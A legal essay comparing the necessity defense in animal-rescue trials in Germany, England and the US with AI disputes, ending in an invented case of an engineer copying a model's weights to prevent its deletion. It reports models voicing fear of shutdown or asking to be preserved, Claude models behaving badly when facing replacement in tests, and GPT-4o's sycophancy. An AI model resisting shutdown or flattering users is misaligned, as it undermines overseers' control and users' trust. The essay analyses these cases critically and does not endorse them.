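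Mass action also makes each defendant's case harder to present. Someone who examined a blind puppy can describe what they saw and why they thought it needed help. A volunteer who traveled from another state, attended one training session and stood by a fence may know about the dogs only from the organizers. What the organizers said could support an honest belief that the rescue was legal, particularly if a lawyer such as Hsiung had told the volunteer so, but it is poor evidence that the volunteer was responding to an emergency. Prosecutors will also have to show what each of the 47 people charged in one group did and intended. Defendants who face 12 and a half years in prison may be less willing to insist on a trial than the small teams who planned for one from the start.

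## Germany and England: courts outside the United States

In February 2018, a German appeal court ruled that necessity justified three activists' night-time entry into a pig farm. The judges in the Utah, California and Wisconsin cases did not let juries consider that defense. The German activists filmed breaches of the animal welfare rules but took no animals, so the ruling covers the kind of investigation that comes before an open rescue, not the rescue itself.

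In England, activists took 18 beagle puppies from a breeder that supplies laboratories. The deciding question at their trials was whether this was dishonest. Two juries convicted and two acquitted.

### The pig farm case

According to the campaigners' account in *Court confirms acquittal for ARIWA animal rights activist*, the farm held 65,000 animals. The local court in Haldensleben acquitted the activists of trespass. Prosecutors appealed to the regional court in Magdeburg, which upheld the acquittals in October 2017, and then to the higher regional court in Naumburg, which also upheld them on February 22, 2018.

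German prosecutors, unlike American ones, can appeal an acquittal, and German judges give written reasons. As a result, the pig farm case produced a ruling on the law in the activists' favor.

### Section 34 step by step

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code makes necessity a justification. An act that would otherwise be a crime is not unlawful if it is done to avert a present danger to life, liberty, property or "another legal interest," there is no other way to avert the danger, and the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) discusses the Naumburg ruling in *Strafbarkeit sogenannter „Stalleinbrüche“* (2018), a briefing on break-ins at animal barns.

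The judges held that animal welfare is a legal interest of this kind. Article 20a of Germany's constitution protects animals, and an animal welfare act and an ordinance on farm animals set out the details. Most scholars agree with the judges, although some think a public interest counts only if it can be traced to the interests of individual people. Because this interest belongs to the public, the judges did not have to treat a pig as a person. They therefore avoided the question that troubled lawyers in California and Wisconsin, whether a hen or a dog can be "someone else."

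They also treated the breaches at the farm as a lasting danger, which can qualify as a present danger. Under this approach, planning does not count against defendants as it did against Hsiung in California, because the danger is the same whichever night they act.

The defense also required that the activists had no other way to avert the danger. Normally, people who learn of a breach must report it to the authorities. The Naumburg judges made an exception where reporting would be hopeless from the start, and the Magdeburg court had found that this was such a case. Officials had covered for unlawful conditions during inspections, regulators had been unable to control those conditions, and the authorities did not pursue breaches without clear evidence.

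The critics Scheuerl and Glock objected that German law requires prosecutors to investigate suspected crimes, so the activists could not assume that only a film would make them act. The Bundestag's research service answers this well, saying that what matters is whether officials would have helped in time, not whether the law required them to.

The ruling is weaker on whether filming could avert the danger. Four months passed between the filming and the authorities' intervention. Scheuerl and Glock argued that this delay greatly reduced the chance of helping the animals and that the activists should have reported their findings at once. The judges thought a delayed effect was enough when the danger was lasting. The research service doubted this, because section 34 exists for situations that require immediate action. An American court that followed *Schoon*, the ruling on the Tucson tax office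 protest, would probably have rejected the defense on this ground, because filming doesn't protect the pigs until officials act on the footage.

The judges found that the animals' considerable suffering outweighed the owners' right to keep people out. They gave particular weight to the owners' own responsibility for the breaches. Critics replied that neither the number of animals nor the length of their suffering should override property rights or allow private citizens to do the regulators' work.

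Finally, the activists had to know the facts that justified the entry. They had reliable information about massive breaches before they went in, and the judges said mere suspicion would not have been enough. The Magdeburg court added that it would have acquitted them even without expert knowledge of the breaches, because under German law people who wrongly believe in facts that would create a necessity lack criminal intent. Hsiung's successful argument in California was similar, except that his mistake was about the law.

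### Why filming was easier to justify

The Magdeburg judges had also relied on section 32, which covers self-defense and the defense of "another." They held that an animal can be "another" and that the section also protects human compassion for animals. The Naumburg judges rejected this part of the reasoning because the activists were not trying to protect the particular pigs in the barn that night.

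People who carried a pig out would not have that difficulty, but they would still have to show that an animal can be "another" under section 32, which most scholars deny. *Die Notwehr*, a set of German lecture notes, says the Naumburg court probably accepted that it can, but the research service says the court took no position. The research service's reading is safer because the judges had already rejected the section 32 defense for a different reason.

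Taking an animal would also be harder to justify under section 34 than filming, because it adds a loss of property to the trespass and prosecutors could argue that filming was a milder way to deal with the danger. The best reply is that a film that brings inspectors four months later won't save an animal that will die this week. Removal may be the only effective means of saving that animal, but the rescuer would have to show that a veterinarian or an inspector would not have come in time. The Naumburg ruling does not settle this, because its reasoning concerns reducing future danger to animals on the farm.

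### The turkey farm conviction

In September 2018, the higher regional court in Stuttgart upheld a trespass conviction for a similar entry. Activists had entered a turkey farm near Schwäbisch Hall at night in May 2015. The poultry industry's association, ZDG, said in *Stalininbrüche punishable by animal rights activists* (2018) that the activists planned to film in several barns for a campaign and for journalists, and that the farmer caught them in the first. The Albert Schweitzer Foundation, an animal welfare group, says that Jonathan Steinhauser and two other investigators filmed horrendous conditions, which experts confirmed. Both accounts could be true if the activists were filming before the farmer arrived.

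The local court and then the regional court in Heilbronn convicted two of the activists. Steinhauser appealed to the higher regional court in Stuttgart, which found no legal error in his conviction. ZDG's president overstated the ruling by calling it a decision by the highest court that left no room for such justifications. The Stuttgart and Naumburg courts have equal rank, and a higher regional court that wants to depart from another's ruling on a point of law must refer the question to the Federal Court of Justice. The Stuttgart judges decided the case themselves, which suggests that they saw no conflict with the Naumburg ruling.

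The different results probably come from different facts. Both higher courts reviewed the law and largely accepted the lower courts' findings. In Magdeburg, those findings were unusually favorable to the activists. The Bundestag's research service highlights the findings that the authorities knew of the breaches and refused to act, and that the activists had reliable information before they entered. Neither side's account of the turkey case shows a similar refusal by officials. The plan in that case to visit several barns for campaign footage also looks more like a search for breaches than a response to known ones.

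Law students in Halle analyzed a similar case in an exam in winter 2020–21. An employee tells an activist that pigs are dying in overcrowded pens. The activist knows that the authority would end the problem at once if he called, but enters the farm at night to collect footage and raise his group's profile. In their model answer in *Übungsklausur*, Rensch, Schwarz and Werres conclude that he is guilty of trespass because a phone call would have been less intrusive and more effective. They mark any other view on this point as an error. They distinguish the Magdeburg case because officials there had ignored repeated tips.

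A second possible explanation is that the courts in the turkey case did not think the conditions were unlawful. The Albert Schweitzer Foundation, which led a constitutional complaint over the conviction, objected that the court had accepted "reasonable grounds" for treating farmed animals poorly. The foundation reports in *Urteil zur Putenmast* that a higher court later found that the usual conditions on turkey farms breach welfare law, because the flocks are too large and crowded and the birds have nowhere to retreat or perch. That ruling would help a future defendant like Steinhauser prove a breach at almost any conventional turkey farm, but the defendant would still have to prove that the authorities would not act on it.

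### Whether the authorities' failure is an exception

Jens Bülte, a German criminal law professor who filed an amicus brief for Hsiung in California, has argued that this kind of official inaction is normal. Bülte (2018), in *Zur faktischen Straflosigkeit institutionalisierter Agrarkriminalität*, contrasts individual acts of cruelty with cruelty on farms. One court fined a woman who trampled 33 mice to death for a fetish video, and another convicted zoo workers who put down three tiger cubs they considered unsuitable for breeding. He writes that someone who commits cruelty a thousand times over, however, goes unpunished and can even expect state subsidies.

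If Bülte is right, the conditions for the Naumburg exception may exist on many farms. But a general pattern does not prove that a particular office would have ignored a particular complaint. *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle*, another set of lecture notes, says that people who break the law for a collective interest usually fail because their act was not necessary. Activists therefore need a record of complaints about the farm they enter.

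The Naumburg ruling also prompted questions about whether parliament should punish barn break-ins more severely. The research service pointed out that a longer maximum sentence would not have changed the outcome, because an act that section 34 justifies is not a crime. To change the result, parliament would have to exclude the defense for animal barns. The service doubted that this would be constitutional and asked why barns should have more protection than other buildings. Utah's legislature took the more direct route after the piglet acquittal, when it barred the argument that people may take an animal because it is sick.

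### The beagles from MBR Acres

MBR Acres breeds dogs at Wyton, in Cambridgeshire, and sells most of them to laboratories. On December 20, 2022, activists from the group now called Animal Rising cut through the fence or climbed over it on ladders and took 20 beagle puppies. They got away with 18, and the other two went back to the breeder. Samuel March, a barrister who represented two of the defendants, describes the preparations in *Activists cleared of "burglary" after rescuing beagle puppies bred for laboratory testing* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026). The group had rented cars and several apartments, used burner phones and kept its teams from knowing each other's plans. But some of the activists waited at the scene to hand themselves in, and others went to police stations later.

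Prosecutors charged 18 people with burglary in June 2024, according to Real Media. The courts divided them among four trials because they would not all fit into one dock.

| Trial | Crown court | Defendants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cambridge | 5 | Guilty |
| January 2026 | Cambridge | 4 | Not guilty |
| February 2026 | Peterborough | 4 | Guilty |
| February–March 2026 | Peterborough | 5 | Not guilty |

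Sources differ on the number of defendants in the January trial. *Sarah-Jane Ewart, Margo Munro Kerr and Meghan Curran’s clients acquitted of burglary*, published by One Pump Court, the chambers of three defense barristers, mentions three, while UnchainedTV counted four. Four is more likely because it fits the total of nine guilty and nine not guilty in Prickett and Bakshi's *Trio guilty of stealing puppies bred for research*.

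In the fourth trial, the defendants admitted that they had helped to enter the building as trespassers and take the dogs permanently. They disputed only that they had acted dishonestly, which the prosecution had to prove for a burglary conviction. Judge Enright told the jurors to decide first what each defendant had genuinely believed, even if the belief was wrong or unreasonable. The prosecution accepted that their beliefs were genuine. The jurors then had to decide whether ordinary decent people, knowing what the defendants believed, would regard taking the dogs as dishonest.

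The defendants could tell the jury that they had researched MBR Acres and believed the dogs were not getting proper care, but they could not say what their sources contained. The first jury appears to have heard a similarly limited case. Hsiung wrote in Simple Heart's *Four Takeaways from the Shocking Conviction in the Beagle Rescue Trial* that the judge had ruled out necessity and excluded key evidence of cruelty. He was not in court and supports the defendants, but his account fits March's description of the later trial.

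The prosecutor, Mitchell Cohen, asked the jurors in the fourth trial whether they would break the law and rely on a jury to excuse them afterwards. March replied that "dishonesty" is a morally charged word and that Parliament had left the jury to decide its limits. Danielle Manson, who represented another defendant, distinguished disobedience from dishonesty. This distinction is useful because ordinary burglars don't publish what they did and give themselves up. But someone who takes a television in full view of the shop staff is still a thief, so openness alone does not rule out dishonesty. The burner phones also show that the group was secretive until the dogs were out.

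The jury deliberated for more than nine hours and acquitted all five defendants, including Rose Patterson, Animal Rising's director, who admitted organizing the removal. CambsNews reported that the television presenter Chris Packham testified about her character.

An English jury can therefore openly consider a moral question that the Utah jurors could approach only indirectly, through the price of a piglet. The Peterborough jurors were following the judge's instructions when they applied their own view of ordinary decency, so their acquittal was not nullification. The acquittal also did not establish that the rescue was justified, since a person can think the activists were wrong to break into MBR Acres without thinking they were dishonest.

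### Why the English juries disagreed

The verdicts are hard to explain by differences between the cases. All four trials concerned the same event and broadly the same facts. Judge Grey presided over both Cambridge trials and Judge Enright over both in Peterborough, and each saw one jury convict and another acquit. The defendants' roles do not explain the pattern either, since the organizer was among those acquitted. The January jury acquitted unanimously in less than 90 minutes. Most likely, jurors disagreed about what ordinary decent people think, and perhaps some lawyers argued the point better than others.

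In *R v Ghosh* (1982), an unrelated case, the Court of Appeal assumed that "ardent anti-vivisectionists" who take animals from laboratories act dishonestly, because they know that others would consider it dishonest. Two of the four juries that later decided real cases disagreed. Neither the acquittals nor the convictions bind other courts.

*Campaigners vow to keep fighting after beagle rescue sentencing* (Elworthy, 2026) reported that three people from the first trial received 18-month prison sentences, suspended for two years, with 120 hours of community service and £860 each in costs. A fourth received a conditional discharge. Others who had joined the same plan left court without a conviction.

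Two later verdicts went against the activists. A fifth jury convicted, by a majority, three men who had taken five puppies from MBR Acres in June 2022. Judge Grey gave one a suspended 21-month sentence and the other two conditional discharges. He accused the men of having "deliberately misused the criminal justice system," and said the defendants in all five trials had in effect blockaded the court by using up weeks of its time. His complaint about delay is reasonable, but people who deny an element of the offense are entitled to a trial, and half of those charged over the December removal were acquitted.

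In September 2026, a jury in Norwich unanimously convicted Patterson and two other activists of stealing three lambs from King Charles's Sandringham estate. The News International's *King Charles estate lamb theft* (2026) reported that they admitted taking the lambs but said the King would have consented because of concerns about the animals' welfare. This defense was harder to make than the one in Peterborough because it depended on what they believed one particular owner would have wanted. FarmingUK's *Activists convicted over theft of lambs from Sandringham Estate* (2026) reported a sentence of 150 hours of unpaid work.

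### What depends on the country

Germany's constitutional protection of animals made the defense easier to argue but did not decide the result, since Steinhauser's conviction stood under the same constitution. A court without a provision like Article 20a could also derive a legal interest from the cruelty laws, and the California judges were willing to assume that harm to an animal might count. English juries acquitted nine people without deciding whether animals have any special legal status.

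The treatment of a continuing danger makes a larger difference. If the California judges had accepted the German view, Hsiung's planning would not have ruled out an emergency, and the dispute would have been about whether he had lawful alternatives. His unanswered complaints would have helped him on that point, but a German court could have asked why he never swore a complaint before a magistrate. It would also have had to decide whether taking hens was the mildest effective way to help them.

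The choice between judge and jury affects how predictable the law is. A German activist can learn from the Naumburg ruling that they need reliable evidence of breaches and proof that the authorities will not act before they enter a barn. The English verdicts offer no such guidance. But a German defendant who cannot meet those conditions has no jury to persuade, while the English defendants had a real chance of acquittal even with most of their evidence excluded. March warned in March 2026 that proposed reforms would take jury trial away from defendants facing charges at this level. A judge would then decide what ordinary decent people consider dishonest.

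## AI disputes so far: campaigns against model retirement and a protest trial

Some disputes about AI already resemble parts of the animal cases. People have campaigned on behalf of AI models that a company was testing or withdrawing, but they used publicity and petitions and did not take the models. Other activists, who think AI endangers humanity, chained shut a door at OpenAI and planned to plead necessity. A San Francisco jury convicted one of them in June 2026.

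### The engineer who found LaMDA a lawyer

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published a transcript in which the model's replies compared being switched off to dying. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, said the evidence did not support his claim, and dismissed him in July.

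Lemoine told Wired that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer. He said he invited one to his house, and that the lawyer began filing papers on LaMDA's behalf after talking with it. He also said Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but Google denied sending one. The episode produced no court ruling on whether an AI system can have a lawyer.

Lemoine gathered evidence from the inside and published it under his own name, roughly as an open rescuer does before entering a farm, and he lost his job for it. His evidence was much weaker than a rescuer's. A veterinarian can examine a hen and find an infection, but a system trained on human writing would probably produce sentences about fearing death whether or not it felt anything. He made the modest demand that Google ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he did not try to remove it from the company's computers.

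### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest campaign over a model concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Many people liked its warm style and used it for companionship as well as work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

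The reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users signed petitions and canceled subscriptions. Some asked the company to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model on February 13.

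Most of these users described losing a companion or a writing partner, while some also thought the company was wronging the model. A court would readily accept that a grieving user is a person, but it would probably say that customers have no right to keep a discontinued product. A claim on the model's behalf avoids that objection but has to establish that the model can be harmed.

There were also reasons to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users too much, and families had sued the company over conversations their relatives had with the model before killing themselves. Anyone trying to save the model would have had to consider the risk to other users.

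A few organizations campaign for AI systems more generally. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which the Texas businessman Michael Samadi says he founded with a chatbot, opposes deleting AI systems that might be conscious. The Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network lobbies lawmakers to prepare for AI that could suffer. Their methods resemble Animal Liberation Victoria's early petitioning and lobbying more than its later rescues.

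Neither Lemoine nor the campaign for GPT-4o is known to have taken a model for the model's own sake. In March 2023, someone anonymously posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had begun sharing with approved researchers about a week earlier, and copies spread quickly. Nothing suggests that the leaker was trying to help LLaMA, and because the leaker stayed anonymous, the leak resembles a masked raid more than an open rescue.

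### What Anthropic promises its retired models

A company retires a model when it withdraws it from use, whether or not it keeps the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement about its development and any preferences it had about future models, and keep a record of the answers, but it did not promise to act on them.

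Anthropic gave several reasons. Users get attached to particular models, and researchers may want to study old ones. The company also thought models might have morally relevant preferences, though it was unsure. It cited safety too, because some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. In early 2026, it went further with the retired model Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to paying users and publishing essays the model wrote.

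These promises weaken the comparison between retirement and slaughter. A hen slaughtered at the Petaluma plant cannot be brought back, but a company that has kept a model's weights can run the model again. Preserving the weights may prevent the harm if it lies in ending the model's existence, while retirement stops any harm that lies in how people treat the model while it is running.

But Anthropic's commitment is a company policy, not a legal duty. The company could change it, and because it lasts only as long as the company exists, it leaves open what would happen to the weights in a bankruptcy. A model's supporters could also object that storing weights nobody runs is a poor substitute for keeping the model in use. That complaint would concern a lasting condition, like the crowding at Sunrise Farms, and it would be just as hard to present as an emergency.

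### Personhood laws and the missing cruelty law

Several American states have decided that AI cannot be a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022 with a statute that also excludes animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment such as rivers. North Dakota added a similar exclusion to its definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred courts and other public bodies from recognizing legal personhood for many things, including AI, land, plants, the weather and nonhuman animals.

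These statutes matter less to the necessity defense than they might seem to, because a legislature can protect something without making it a person. Utah denies legal personhood to both pigs and chatbots, yet it still punishes cruelty to pigs. The German judges in the Naumburg case similarly found a legal interest in animal welfare without treating the pigs as persons.

An AI model lacks that protection as well. In California, Hsiung could at least argue that the legislature had made it a crime to neglect hens. No American state has a cruelty law for AI, and existing animal cruelty laws would be hard to apply to it, so someone who wanted to swear a complaint before a magistrate about a model's treatment would have no offense to name. California's statute, for example, defines an animal to include "every dumb creature" and describes cruelty in terms of physical pain or suffering.

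A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Such a declaration would give prosecutors a strong argument that the state had already considered and rejected the alleged harm, even though a vote cannot settle whether a machine feels anything. That is one of the grounds on which courts refuse a necessity defense.

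### Whether a model could have interests

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that, in the near future, some AI systems will be conscious or will have interests because they can set and pursue their own goals. This argument does not depend on believing what chatbots say about themselves. The paper does not claim that any existing model has reached that point, but it recommends that companies look for evidence and prepare policies before the question becomes urgent.

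The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes the opposing view in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026). He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, with a body that must keep regulating itself to survive, and that a computer program is not alive in this sense, however well it writes. He thinks people attribute minds to chatbots largely because they have only ever encountered fluent language in other people.

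Seth's argument rests on a theory of consciousness that many of his colleagues dispute, so it can't rule out the possibility that Long and Sebo describe. Their precautionary argument gives a company good reason to keep weights and study its models, since doing so costs relatively little, but it offers much less support to someone who wants to break the law for a particular model today. That person needs evidence that this model is being harmed. The farm cases depended on this kind of evidence, and there is not yet an accepted AI equivalent of the laboratory report on Ethan, the chicken from the Foster Farms truck.

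### The chained door at OpenAI

Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, has nearly the opposite concern. Its members expect AI that can outperform people at every task (superintelligence) to kill everyone, so the group wants a permanent worldwide ban on it.

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of the group protested outside OpenAI's offices on Third Street in San Francisco. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, they put a chain and a large padlock on the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy,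 2025) reports that three members had chained themselves to the doors, but KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports, as the prosecutors do, that they sat in front.

Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, was the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanors:

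1. interfering with a business;
2. trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
3. unlawful assembly;
4. refusing to disperse at a riot.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. Kaufmyn said she was willing to accept the consequences and was "just focused on getting the message out."

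Stop AI used the courts much as DxE does. Its members acted in public, waited for the police and hoped to question a powerful witness. In November 2025, someone from the public defender's office served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a public event. The court quashed the subpoena in December, and Kaufmyn's team hoped to issue another if the judge allowed the necessity defense. An acquittal could not have made it legal for the group to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances, though some supporters had hoped it would. The Utah verdict created no right to rescue for the same reason.

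About 20 members attended a press conference on the steps of City Hall before the hearing, but only one news outlet came. The group had received more attention the previous December, after it warned OpenAI and the police that a co-founder it had expelled might become violent. He disappeared, and no attack followed.

### The necessity defense and the verdict

Kaufmyn said she was protecting human beings, so her defense avoided the question that had troubled Hsiung's lawyers, which was whether an animal or a machine can be "someone else." She also had unusually good evidence that her belief was reasonable. Farm owners deny that their animals are suffering, but Altman himself had said that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us." Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool,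 It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Kaufmyn's necessity defense was weakest on the requirement of an emergency. Before the trial, she told reporters that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years," according to KQED. Even if she was right, this left time for lawful action, so she faced the same obstacle as Hsiung. The officers had also offered the protesters a lawful alternative, sitting on the sidewalk a few feet away. Kaufmyn could fairly reply that this would not have kept anyone out of the building, but blocking the door for part of a Saturday was also unlikely to affect the danger she described.

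Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reported on June 10 that the jury had found her guilty on all four counts. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention necessity, so it is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert kept the defense from the jurors or they heard it and rejected it. Exclusion seems more likely because the ruling against Hsiung, issued about six weeks earlier, gave California trial judges a reason to refuse the defense to people who had planned their protest.

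The same ruling might also have helped Kaufmyn in another way, because one of the charges she faced was trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, and the appeal judges had overturned Hsiung's conviction for that offense. A Stop AI member who had relied on a lawyer's opinion that the blockade was legal could have asked for an instruction on mistake of law. Kaufmyn's stated readiness to go to jail does not prove that she thought the blockade was illegal, but someone who had received firm legal assurances would not usually talk that way.

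District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end." In its account, her office did not report that anyone was hurt or trapped. But a chained door can be dangerous in a fire, which would have weakened a claim of necessity.

Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, about half what she had expected, and a stay-away order. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she would serve seven days, starting on August 14, after credit for time already spent in jail. Mishaan said that Begert had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues." Democracy Now! still listed "interfering with a business" among her offenses when it interviewed her in jail that month, perhaps confusing the dismissed charge with the similar trespass charge.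 The program described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI.

### Why the blockade was indirect disobedience

Kaufmyn broke the laws against trespassing and refusing to disperse to oppose something other than those laws, which is the usual mark of indirect disobedience as the federal judges defined it in *Schoon*. That decision does not bind California's courts, but it helps explain why the necessity defense fits Stop AI so poorly.

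Locking OpenAI's front door for a few hours was less direct than blocking the carcinogen delivery that the judges in *Schoon* imagined, which would keep that dose of poison out of the water. The lock does not keep any particular dangerous system from being built, since the staff can work from home or come back on Monday, and other companies are building the same technology. Kaufmyn could have argued that her act was still direct because the danger she feared arguably comes from OpenAI, but Stop AI needs governments to ban the technology to end that danger. The closest California case is the protest at the nuclear missile plant, where the court also rejected a necessity defense.

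Someone who saw the AI as the victim would be more like a rescuer who carries out one hen, and might hope to end the harm to a single copy of a model. Stop AI's members could not achieve their aim on that scale because, in their view, a single AI system left running anywhere might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

Leahy's own work is an example of the lawful alternative. He briefs members of Congress and wants governments to make building superintelligence a crime, as building a nuclear bomb is. He said that most of those he talked to had not heard about the issue before and were often very concerned. A prosecutor could cite this as evidence that lobbying had barely been tried. A defendant who believed only a year was left would answer that legislation takes too long. She might be allowed to make that argument to a jury in Washington State, where the clergyman on the railroad tracks won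 the right to do so.

Other protests have been lawful. In 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who was also arrested at OpenAI, went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded that Amodei meet him. He stopped after 30 days without a reply, saying his body was beginning to shut down. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of another hunger strike there on December 2, 2026. Prosecutors can cite such protests as proof that activists have lawful ways to be heard. A defendant could respond that Reichstadter went a month without an answer.

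## An imagined public removal of an AI model, tested against the law

Joan Pruitt is an invented engineer at an invented AI company in San Francisco. On March 2, the company tells its staff that on March 31 it will delete Heron, a model it no longer sells, and every stored copy of its weights. Pruitt thinks Heron may be conscious and that deleting it would wrong it. Some of the model's replies to staff contain objections to the plan and requests that someone keep a copy. She writes to her manager, the model welfare team and two directors, and offers to pay for the storage. They all refuse. A lawyer gives her a written opinion that necessity would justify making a copy. On March 29, she copies Heron. The next morning, she posts a video in which she gives her name and her reasons and holds up the opinion. She says the copy is sealed, nobody is running it, and she will wait at home for the police.

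No court is known to have decided a case like this, so any prediction about Pruitt is an inference from decisions about hens, stray cats, marijuana and stolen source code.

Unlike every open rescuer, Pruitt takes a copy. When activists carried a hen out of Sunrise Farms, the farm had one hen fewer and that hen was out of danger. After Pruitt copies Heron, the company still has the original and will still delete it on March 31. Her copy preserves all of Heron that matters if what matters is the pattern of numbers in its weights. But if each running instance is a separate subject, she has saved none of them and has only made it possible to start more.

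### Whether deletion is a harm the law recognizes

California's necessity instruction covers "bodily harm or evil" to the defendant or "someone else." The judges in Hsiung's appeal assumed that a hen might qualify. But in their opinion, reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, they also quoted an older statement that California decisions uniformly require "threatened physical harm." Heron has no body, so Stilt's argument that an animal counts as "someone else" because its body can be hurt works against Pruitt.

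Pruitt would get more help from Berry's brief for the Nonhuman Rights Project. In a passage Roemer quotes, Berry attacked Descartes' description of animals as machines that "eat without pleasure, cry without pain," and argued that the trial judge's ruling depended on the same view. Pruitt's lawyer could say that people have been badly wrong before about what can suffer. But Heron, unlike a pig, is a machine, so Descartes' mistake about animals is a reason for caution rather than evidence that software can suffer.

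Some courts accept damage to property as the harm, and a treatise that the appeal judges cited argues that a low threshold for harm is safe because defendants must still prevent more harm than they cause. A judge who took that view could accept a doubtful harm and let the jury weigh it against the harm the defendant caused. But Pruitt cannot rely on the loss of the weights, since a company that deletes its own model has chosen that loss, so she needs to show harm to Heron itself.

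She also needs some public policy that supports her defense. In *People v. Suzanna Savedra Youngblood* (2001), the case of the 92 cats, the California Court of Appeal treated public policy as mainly the legislature's business. The judges held that California's shelter laws "occupy the field" of what to do with strays, so the defendant could not substitute her own rule. No comparable code governs when a company may delete a model, so Pruitt could correctly argue that she has overridden nobody's policy except her employer's. But she has no law to cite in her favor, whereas Hsiung could cite a cruelty statute. In a state that has barred legal personhood for AI, a prosecutor would add that lawmakers had already considered the subject.

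The reason for the deletion could decide the case. If a court had ordered the company to destroy Heron because of how it obtained the training data, Pruitt would be defying a lawful public decision, much as the woman with the cats did, and would probably lose on that ground alone.

### Whether the date makes an emergency

The deletion has a date, which none of the deaths at Sunrise had, and it is irreversible if the company really destroys every copy. (Where a company retires a model but keeps the weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, this part of the defense fails at once.)

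But the appeal judges relied on a dictionary definition of an emergency as unforeseen, and Pruitt had four weeks' notice. They also treated legal advice as a sign of planning. A trial judge who applied the Hsiung opinion closely could refuse the instruction without considering anything else about her.

Pruitt's best answer is that the company chose the date. The harm in her case would happen on March 31, whereas nothing about the hens made May 29 the day to go to Sunrise. She would look more like a person reacting to events if she had had one day's notice, while six months would have given her time for a lawsuit. If she had copied Heron on March 3, the danger would still have been four weeks off. A defendant in her position does best by using the notice period for lawful requests and acting at the very end, which is roughly what she did. She may have a better claim than Hsiung on this point,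 but it would probably still fail because the opinion's wording leaves little room for a deadline that everyone could foresee.

### What else she could have done

Pruitt asked three times inside the company and had few options outside it. She could not file the sworn complaint that Hsiung skipped, because it covers only cruelty to animals. Even a stray cat has more protection than a model, since a California shelter must hand over an impounded cat if a nonprofit rescue group asks for it before the shelter puts it down. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but deleting a model ordinarily violates no law.

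Her lawyer would say this proves she had no adequate legal alternative. The prosecutor would say she had no remedy because there was no legal wrong, and that people may not invent both the wrong and the remedy. The prosecutor's argument fits better with California courts' description of necessity as a public policy decision not to punish a proven crime.

She also had not tried every alternative. She could have gone public before making the copy instead of afterwards, since publicity brought GPT-4o back for six months. She could have looked for a buyer, as rescue groups did for the Ridglan beagles, though a company that cares about secrecy would be reluctant to sell. And if anyone was already suing the company over conversations with Heron, she could have written to their lawyers, who could have asked the judge to order the company to preserve the weights as evidence. Writing to them would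 have been easy and more likely to work than a letter to a director.

### A copy that nobody can recall

A hen taken to a sanctuary can't be copied, and a court can order her return. Anyone who gets hold of Heron can run as many instances as their machines allow, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Once it has spread, neither Pruitt nor the company can get it back.

The danger to people depends on what Heron can do and why the company wanted it gone. If it was merely old, the danger may be small. If testers had found that it gave useful help with weapons, keeping a copy in a private home could easily be worse than any harm she prevented. One engineer may not know which is true.

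Pruitt's copy also puts Heron at risk, and she cannot dismiss that risk, because if Heron can suffer, as she believes, so can its copies. Suppose her copy has one chance in 1,000 of leaking, and that strangers would then run 100,000 instances and mistreat one in ten. The expected number of mistreated instances is ten, compared with one model preserved. These figures are made up, and a careful custodian might make a leak much less likely. But the case of the 92 cats is an uncomfortable precedent. Their owner also said she was saving them, but she kept them in a trailer with less than one square foot each, and a jury convicted her of cruelty.

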